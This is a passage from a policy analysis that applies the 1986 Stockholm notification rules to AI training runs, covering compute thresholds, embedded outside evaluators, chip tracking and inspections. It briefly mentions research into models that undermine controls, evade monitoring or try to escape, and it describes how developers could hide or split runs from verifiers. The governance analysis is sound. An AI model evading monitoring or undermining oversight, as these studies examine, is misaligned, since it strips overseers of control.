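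These reports could not replace advance notice, because they describe the past. A run on the whole example cluster would reach 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the two weeks before a report was due. The report would show only a larger share for capabilities research, so readers could not tell one enormous run from thousands of experiments. A company could add a forecast for the coming weeks, but Dean and Larsen's proposal focuses on verifying what has already happened.

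### An audit error of 6%

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit has strong reasons to understate its research. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could still keep the error to about 6%. The figure is their own estimate, not the result of an audit.

If the 6% refers to all of a company's computing power, a declared research share of 20% could be 26%, almost a third more than the company admits. On the example cluster, the difference is 6,000 chips, which would reach 10^25 FLOP in 48 days and 10^26 in about 16 months. An audit this accurate would easily expose a company that claimed 20% and used 66%, but it could not rule out a hidden run above the European threshold.

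The error also grows if executives lie, employees hide a project from them, or a company sorts every doubtful case in its own favour. Dean and Larsen expect that legal liability would make chief executives and boards check their figures carefully. That is plausible for a publicly traded company, but less so for one whose government wants the research kept secret.

### How well a model predicts text

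In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the model itself. He asked developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pre-training loss.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate the loss, the developer takes a text that the model has not seen, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

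loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

When the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, measured on its own unpublished code. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest model. The scores must be losses, since perplexity cannot be below 1. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

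Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross them until they understand and can monitor their models better. He does not say in the essay where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

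Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers perplexity to a measure of compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, summarises them:

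- Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.
- A developer can make its score worse, for example by changing how it trains, without making the model less capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

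Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The first objection is the most serious, and the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own models. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Toby Ord, quoted in the same blog post, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of test text is small.

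For advance notice, the three measures compare as follows.

| | FLOP of one run | Compute allocation report | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training starts | Good estimate for large runs | Only if the company adds a forecast | Forecast from small test runs |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Number of chips, their speed and running time | An auditor with access to the logs | The trained model and an agreed secret text |
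| Reinforcement learning | Included if all stages count | Included | Missed |
| Better algorithms | Missed | Includes the research that produces them | Included for pre-training |

### Troops or tanks

The Stockholm negotiators also used more than one measure. States had to announce an exercise if it involved at least 13,000 troops or at least 300 tanks. If an exercise had needed to reach both numbers, adding the second measure would have made the rule easier to avoid.

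A rule for AI could combine measures in the same way. Suppose a company uses 66% of the example cluster for experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. In 90 days it could complete about 200 of them, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, though none would reach even the European threshold. A rule that applied to any run above 10^26 FLOP, or to any company whose research used more than that amount in a quarter, would cover this work. It would also cover a model that the company improved continuously, and companies would gain less by dividing a run into parts, as armies could divide exercises.

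Text prediction is a weaker candidate for the second measure because a rival government cannot see a model's loss. Inspectors could count tanks in a field, and satellites can at least show how large a data centre is. To learn a model's loss, a government would have to accept the developer's figure or gain access to the model, and the developer knows better than anyone how to make the figure look worse.

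The largest companies would exceed a threshold on total research computing power every quarter, so their rivals would learn nothing new from hearing that they had crossed it. They would learn more from hearing that an exceptionally large run was starting. Total computing power is therefore better suited to a regular report, in which readers look for sudden changes, and the size of a run is better suited to a notice sent before it begins.

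## Observers of declared training and inspections for undeclared training

Under the Stockholm Document, states invited observers to military exercises they had announced, and could demand entry for inspectors where they suspected another state of holding an unannounced one. AI has had something like the observers since the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises. But no agreement lets one government inspect another country's data centres for undeclared training.

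### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and workspace. Dario Amodei had promised such access in September. In the passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he wanted evaluators to assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

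METR's work had begun before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees to an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

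That assessment covered the pace of the company's research rather than one training run from start to finish. Still, evaluators who can see internal figures on training compute would be unlikely to miss a run that used most of the company's chips.

METR publishes its own results, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about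 what it showed.

Anthropic had much stronger rights over an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it altogether, but it redacted nothing. It removed a great deal from the later evaluation, in which the evaluators had seen more. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions, but the public doesn't necessarily learn more.

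The evaluators do use their freedom to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's announcement gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that it cannot publish. This is the most awkward detail for a system of training notices, because the notices would consist of that information. However, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that it minds disclosing broad ranges less than exact figures.

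### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Depending on the task, evaluators may see source code, training data, the systems that monitor models, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

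| Evaluator | What it examines | Does it watch a run in progress? | Particular limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, including training compute, and interviews | It could, but its first assessment covered the pace of research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research | Selected checkpoints, training data, test results and internal use | In part, over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation of what employees say, or independent proof |
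| Goodfire | The inner workings of models | Yes, this is its main task | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, sample outputs and monitoring records | It studies one run, the largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The general terms |
| Transluce | A handful of models, safety tests and transcripts of earlier runs | No | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

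METR's task at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run that the company's own tests missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run. A threshold on pre-training alone would not cover reinforcement learning, so that stage is a good place to have an outsider.

Goodfire comes closest to watching training as it happens. OpenAI describes Goodfire's purpose as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. But its findings go first to the researchers whose run it is watching, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

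Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

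Critics find the access too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

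Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report.

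The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would make a notification system unworkable, though it seems minor in a six-week pilot. A model still in training is internal-only, so an evaluator bound by the ban could probably not confirm in public that an announced run was taking place.

These arrangements also have a political origin. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the same accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that Sam Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he said evaluators would have employee-level access. A pledge to work with an auditor leaves open how much the auditor sees, which can vary as much as it does between METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI.

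### What a rival government would learn

The case for having outsiders present during training is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by questioning the model.

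The Stockholm observers came from other states and reported to their own governments. METR's evaluators see far more than any foreign officer did near Minsk, but they work for a private organisation, the company admitted them, and much of what they learn stays confidential.

Gyges doubts that METR can restrain even Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would have to withdraw from the audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The evaluators' record so far, including METR's public disagreement with Anthropic, is evidence against the suspicion that they will write what the company wants. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer, and it would matter more to a Chinese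 official, who cannot question or replace METR's staff.

Evaluating several companies in one exercise would at least make them easier to compare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. If every large developer accepted the same evaluators on the same terms, none could say that it had given outsiders access while its rivals had not.

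In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises the more basic worry that companies do not yet make safety claims anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, which makes talk of "auditing" premature. This is convincing for a claim such as "our model would not try to escape our control". It applies much less to a training notice, which gives a run's approximate size and start date. An evaluator with access to the company's compute records could check those in an afternoon and publish the answer in two sentences, with no evidence for the company to redact.

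### Checking a declared figure

When no evaluator is present, an official has to judge whether the declared number of operations is plausible. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla describe two ways to estimate the number of operations and suggest comparing the results. The hardware estimate uses the chips and their running time, and the parameter estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of data.

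For the 90-day run on the example cluster, both estimates come to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. They will rarely agree so well, even when everyone is honest. Three ordinary causes are enough to produce a gap of about two:

- The official assumes 40% utilisation, but the chips achieved 30%. The hardware estimate is then 1.33 times too high.
- The chips saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. This can raise the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, another factor of 1.33.
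- Faults forced the company to repeat 15% of the run.

These multiply to 2.0 (1.33 × 1.33 × 1.15). An official who investigated every twofold gap would therefore investigate many innocent companies.

A tenfold gap is much harder to explain by such things. It can still come from a misunderstanding, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but activates 100 billion at a time, an official who puts the total into the formula gets an answer ten times too high. The notice form should therefore ask for active parameters. A tenfold gap would then suggest that the company has left something out, such as a second run on the same chips, or has given false figures.

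Both sets of numbers in the comparison come from the developer, so a company that lies consistently will pass. Erben and colleagues therefore point to others who have their own records, especially companies that rent out computing power.

A provider renting out the whole example cluster for 90 days would record 216 million chip-hours, while a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million. If the customer had declared a run of that size and nothing else, the official would ask what the other 147 million chip-hours were for. The customer might have a good answer, such as serving its users, and the official could not disprove it from the provider's records alone. Provider records are also no help when a developer owns its data centre. A provider that has invested in its customer also has a reason not to look closely.

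### Finding the chips

All these checks start from a declaration. To find a run that nobody declared, a government first needs to know where the chips are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a government can follow them from the factory, whereas a data centre can be anywhere. Separate data centres may also be able to train one model together, so finding the largest ones is not enough. In a later paper, Scher and other colleagues were fairly confident that intelligence services could find sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips. The two views are consistent if satellites and power records reveal the large sites and chip records are mainly needed to find the small ones.

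The simplest method, already available, is for inspectors to visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires permission to enter, and it misses any chips smugglers diverted before the first count.

A newer method would use response times to estimate a chip's location. Servers around the world would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, and the owner would reveal only a rough location.

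The chip has to digitally sign its answer with a secret key stored only inside it. If someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before a government could rely on these signatures. Covering chips already in use would also take years, unless owners added a second processor beside each one.

Scher and Thiergart mention 5,000 chips as an amount that might contribute to a large run spread over many sites. A site with that many chips of the type in the example cluster would need 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 19 months to reach 10^26. Twenty such sites would match the whole cluster if connecting them didn't slow the training, but in practice it would. Companies have little reason to train this way while large runs are legal and only need announcing. A government determined to cheat on a ban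 would have a strong reason to do so. A notification system can therefore probably manage with less monitoring of small sites than a treaty like the one Scher later helped to draft.

### Showing what known chips are not doing

A neighbour that knows a data centre holds 100,000 chips still cannot tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method for finding out. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

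The example cluster has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 7.9% of them. To rule out a hidden run of that size within the year, the operator has to account convincingly for more than 92% of its chip-hours, or more than 99.2% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, 7% of the computing power was idle. If the verifier accepted the same idle share for the example cluster without checking it, the operator could use those hours for a run of 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly nine times the European threshold.

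One way to check the register is to repeat parts of it. The verifier picks some of the declared jobs at random, runs them again and compares the results. Suppose the register divides the year's work into equal pieces, and the operator has written false entries for the 7.9% that really went into a hidden run. The chance of picking at least one false entry in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − 0.079)^*n*.

With 37 tries, the verifier's chance of finding a false entry reaches 95%. For a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier needs 377 tries. These numbers are small because they depend on the share of entries that are false, not on the size of the register. If each entry covered an hour's work by 1,000 chips, the register would have 876,000 entries, and repeating the work in 377 of them would cost very little.

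Repeating a job requires its code and data, so the work must take place in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The calculation also assumes that a repeat always exposes a false entry. But two runs of the same code can give slightly different results, so the verifier would need to allow some tolerance, and an operator could try to hide a false entry within it.

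Another approach is to make a large run physically impractical by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Groups that are training one model together must constantly send each other corrections. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per correction, one complete exchange is two terabytes. Answering customers needs far less traffic. A group of 128 chips in the example cluster, running the same model, writes about 25,600 tokens a second, or roughly 100 kilobytes of text. Through a connection limited to that speed, one exchange of corrections would take more than seven months. With a connection a hundred times faster, it would still take over two days, and a run needs many thousands of exchanges.

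Scher and Thiergart consider such bandwidth limits especially promising, because they need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would check the cables and leave cameras in place. The limits get weaker as researchers find ways to train with less communication. They are also less effective against reinforcement learning, because much of it looks the same as serving customers. The owner must give up large-scale training on those chips, which is acceptable for a data centre built to serve customers but not for one that trains models for part of the year.

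Their assessment of what is ready dates from November 2024:

| Method | What it can show | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Where declared chips are | Permission to enter |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Better protection against tampering |
| Bandwidth limits | That a group of chips cannot join a large run | Small changes to equipment, access and monitoring |
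| Repeating declared jobs | That the register is true | A data centre both sides trust |
| Measuring power use and similar signals | Perhaps whether chips are training | Methods that a state cannot fool |
| A secure processor beside each chip | That the chip's memory matches the declared job | Design, testing and installation |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of claim | Legal protection for those who speak |

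Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years have passed, and no international agreement requires such a device. Scher and Thiergart warned that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but said that governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access. For example, if a government lets inspectors walk through the building, the chips inside don't need to report their location.

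### An inspection at 36 hours' notice

The Stockholm Document gave inspectors entry within 36 hours of a request, which worked because an army could not hide a division in that time. A data centre's operator, however, can save and pause a training run and give the chips other work within minutes, so inspectors who arrive 36 hours later and check what the chips are doing may learn nothing about what they did before.

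The chips themselves are much harder to remove. If each server holds eight, the example cluster has 12,500 servers, and clearing the building in 36 hours would mean taking out almost 350 an hour, in view of satellites. A short-notice visit is therefore a good way to find out how many chips a site has, how they are connected and whether the site matches its declaration. Four inspectors, as under Stockholm, could not examine every server in the 48 hours Stockholm allowed, because at one minute per server they would need 52 hours without a break. They would have to count the racks and open a random sample.

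The 36-hour delay gives the operator time to change what inspectors will find, so they need evidence that existed before the request. The delay matters little for the size of a run, because in that time the cluster performs 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2% of the 90-day run. Operators could calculate a digital fingerprint of their job records every day and send it to the other government. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the records but no longer matches them if anyone changes them afterwards. When inspectors arrived, they would choose a few hours from the past month, and the operator would have to produce records that match the fingerprints it had already sent. An operator could still falsify its records from the beginning, but it would have to do so every day, before it knew which day inspectors would ask about, and keep the records consistent with the electricity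 meter.

The Stockholm Document's exemption for restricted areas would cause more trouble. It barred inspectors from military installations and other places where access was normally limited. Every large data centre limits access to its machine halls, so the same wording would let the host keep inspectors out of them. A workable rule would protect information instead of rooms. Inspectors could walk through every hall, count the equipment, photograph cable connections with a camera the host has checked, and read the power meters, but they could not log in to anything or open files.

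Governments would still want to keep foreigners out of data centres that do military or intelligence work, and those are where a rival would most suspect a secret run. The host might let inspectors see only the outside of such a building and check the capacity of its power supply, which limits the number of chips inside. That would at least show whether the site was big enough for a large training run.

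Companies need to protect things such as the model's parameters, their training methods and their customers' data. For checks that involve any of these, Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas within a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data hidden from both. Some Nvidia chips already offer a version of this. It may be good enough against an ordinary thief, but they doubt that today's chips would hold out against a well-funded state, and the other party to the agreement would be one.

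The experience with private evaluators suggests that companies are far from accepting more intrusive inspections. OpenAI chose its four assessors and approves the Transluce staff who enter, yet it still gives none of them access to its internal messages. It would be very unlikely to let officers of a foreign government read its job records. The host would also have to assume that some inspectors were spies, as Moscow did for decades before 1986. Even without computer access, inspectors would learn the layout, cooling and power supply of a site that their government might one day want to sabotage. In the near future, it seems possible for inspectors to count chips and check cables if governments want that, but not to establish what the chips computed.

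That leaves people as the best source on undeclared training. A very large run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them can report it, regardless of what technical monitoring can prove. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and note that both have strong precedents. An inspection agreement could include the right to interview staff in private. Such an agreement would protect an engineer in California much better than one in a country where reporting a state secret means prison, so the government with more to fear from its own employees would gain more from the exchange.

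## A schedule for training runs worked out on the Stockholm pattern

The schedule below is an illustration that no government, company or researcher seems to have proposed. It starts by copying the Stockholm rules literally, with training computation in place of troops, and departs from them where the copy would not work for today's AI developers.

### Four levels in FLOP

The Stockholm Document attached different duties to exercises of 13,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 75,000 troops. The three higher numbers are 1.3, 3.1 and 5.8 times the lowest. Once a drafter picks the amount of computation at which notice begins, these multiples give the other three levels.

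| Exercise | Multiple | Training run | Duty | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 troops | 1 | 10^26 FLOP | Notice 42 days ahead | 29 days |
| 17,000 troops | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Invite observers | 38 days |
| More than 40,000 troops | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | In the calendar or not at all | 90 days |
| More than 75,000 troops | 5.8 | 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Early information or not at all | 168 days |

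The schedule starts at 10^26, the threshold in the American rule of 2024. That figure is as arbitrary as the Stockholm Document's 13,000 troops. A drafter who prefers the European threshold of 10^25 can divide every figure by ten.

### Two runs put through the rules

The 90-day run on the example cluster comes to 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP. The third level is 3.08 × 10^26 before rounding, so the run passes it on its last day. If the run is to start on 1 September 2029, the dates are as follows:

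1. By 15 November 2027, the developer's government sends early information if the developer is already planning the run.
2. By 15 November 2028, the government lists the run in its calendar. If it doesn't, the developer may not start the run in 2029.
3. By 21 July 2029, it sends the full notice and invites observers.
4. By 11 August, the other governments name their observers.

The developer could avoid the second step by training for 88 days instead of 90. It would lose 2% of the computation and no longer need a calendar entry. West Germany's exercise of 39,000 troops in 1989 suggests that planners notice such thresholds.

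A run twice as large, at 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, takes 180 days on the same cluster or 90 days on two of them. This run can go ahead only if the developer gave early information about it by the November 2027 deadline. A developer that thinks of the run one day after that deadline has to wait 777 days, until 1 January 2030, or cut the run by a little over 7% so that it needs only the calendar entry.

Observers should be present from the start of a training run if its planned total computation is above the observation level. The Stockholm rule requires hosts to admit observers while an exercise is above that level, measured by the number of troops in the field, which rises and falls. Because the computation spent on a run accumulates, the same rule would bring observers to the 90-day run on day 38, and they would miss the first five weeks.

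### The levels against today's largest runs

By recent estimates, the largest training run already exceeds all four of these levels. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) relays higher figures that the New York Times published in October, based on Epoch's estimates. They put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, or fifty million times as much as GPT-1. That multiple works out to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

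If OpenAI began that run in early 2026, its government would have had to send early information about it by 15 November 2024, three months before the release of Grok 3, the first model known to exceed 10^26.

The example cluster is still a realistic size for one run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI's chips are newer and faster than those in the example. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 400,000 were to come online for what comes next. Even at the example's speed, a run on 400,000 chips would pass all four levels in 42 days, which is exactly the length of the notice period.

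Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the biggest sites, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, 15 times the size of the example cluster. A run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would reach the notice level in 46 hours and the highest level in 11 days. It could begin and end within the Stockholm calendar's 14-day start window.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell which level a run had reached, because the second level is only 1.3 times the first. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's test scores, and when it checked this method against known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The European guidelines allow even a developer's own estimate to be off by 30%, which is as large as the gap between the two levels. The separate level for observers therefore serves little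 purpose, and merging it with one of the others would be simpler.

### How many notices there would be

The number of notices looks manageable for some years. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That is about 20 new models in 2026 and an average of about 57 a year from 2027 to 2029. European foreign ministries handled the notices for the 48 notifiable exercises their states held in 1987.

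The projection is uncertain, ranging from 10 models in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one for the start of 2027, and from 61 to 528 for 2030. It counts only publicly known models and excludes later versions built on the same training run. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the middle estimate may be too high.

The same disclosure is an argument for a lower notice level. Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Starting from 33, that is roughly 20 to 80 new models a year, which a few officials could still manage if each notice is short. Officials would not read the notices if the number reached the far higher upper estimate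 in the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

### Fixed levels, scheduled increases or a ranking

If training computation grows fourfold a year, the largest run will grow from the lowest level to the highest in ln 5.8 ÷ ln 4 = 1.27 years, or about 15 months. Fourfold is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, and fivefold growth for the largest language models since 2020, which would shorten the time to 13 months. The longest Stockholm notice could last 25.5 months, so a run that was unusually large when a government announced it could be ordinary in size by the time it started.

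**Fixed levels** are easy to plan around. They make sense if governments mainly fear what a model can do, because a run of a given size produces a more capable model every year. By that reasoning, the level should even fall over time. Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. They say a regulator might raise it if the models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many small developers under a rule meant for large ones. They add that the right level also depends on how capable attackers are and how well society can defend itself.

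Fixed thresholds work badly for the two prohibitions. The Stockholm negotiators meant the prohibitions for exceptional exercises, but within a year or two every leading developer's normal training runs would exceed the thresholds.

**Scheduled increases** avoid this as long as the forecast behind them is accurate. Suppose the calendar level is 3.1 × 10^26 in 2026, when the largest run is about 9 × 10^26, and the level quadruples every January. The table gives the largest run as a multiple of the level.

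| Year | Level fixed, runs grow 4× | Level rises 4×, runs grow 5× | Level rises 4×, runs grow 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 12 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 2028 | 46 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 2029 | 186 | 5.7 | 0.7 |

In the last column, the level has overtaken the largest run in the world by 2029, and the prohibition no longer applies to anyone. This could happen, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and single runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. Part of the past growth also came from longer runs, and Epoch AI calculates that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Training times have been growing 1.4-fold a year and should reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

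**A ranking** adjusts automatically as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. This works well in a database, where all the releases are in the past, but a developer planning a run doesn't know what its competitors are planning. A notification system could get round that by basing the threshold on the previous year's declared runs. Setting it at a tenth of the largest one, for example, would cover few runs, since in a typical year only three notable models have used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest.

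But a ranking cannot work with long notice. A government that must send early information by November 2027 about a run in 2029 needs to know the level for 2029 by then, and a ranking based on the runs of 2028 will not exist yet. Of the adjustable rules, only a schedule published several years ahead sets the level in time.

It is probably best to treat the notice and calendar duties differently. Sending a notice takes little effort and barely delays a well-prepared developer, so the notice level can stay at 10^26 until the number of notices becomes a burden, perhaps around 2030. The calendar duty can stop a run, so its level should rise to 1.2 × 10^27 in 2027, 5 × 10^27 in 2028 and 2 × 10^28 in 2029. Observers could attend the runs above the calendar level, probably only a few a year.

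The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses that training the largest models will take 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and 2 × 10^28 in 2028. That is almost fourfold growth a year, and would put the largest run of 2028 at four times that year's level. If growth turned out differently, the participants could correct the schedule at a yearly review, but only for years whose deadlines had not passed. If they failed to agree, the levels would keep rising as planned, whereas the Vienna thresholds stayed fixed.

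### Filling in the calendar a year ahead

By the Stockholm deadline of 15 November, an AI developer could name a 14-day start window for a run in January or February of the next year, but it would be guessing for a run that December.

The calendar can require an entry 13.5 months before a run starts, but developers typically begin planning the run's infrastructure only 3 to 12 months ahead. The method may also change late in the process. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says companies experiment first to be sure that they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before committing so much computing power to it. Start dates can change too. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 lasted at least six weeks, at least three times the length of the Stockholm window.

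A wrong date would not break the rules, because the Stockholm states could correct a calendar entry as late as the 42-day notice. Omitting a run would be more serious, because a developer that decided on 16 November 2028 to do a run above the calendar level could not start until 1 January 2030. At the fourfold yearly rate, the largest runs in the world would grow almost fivefold in those 411 days. An army could hold the same exercise a year later and lose little, but a developer would be a generation behind. The wait would also build up the "software overhang" that Lifland warned about.

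Developers would protect themselves by listing every run they might want. The Stockholm rules did nothing to discourage this, but for AI, a developer's computing capacity limits how many runs it can plausibly list. The example cluster can perform 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for four 90-day runs, so a developer with this cluster that listed ten such runs would have to explain which chips it meant to use.

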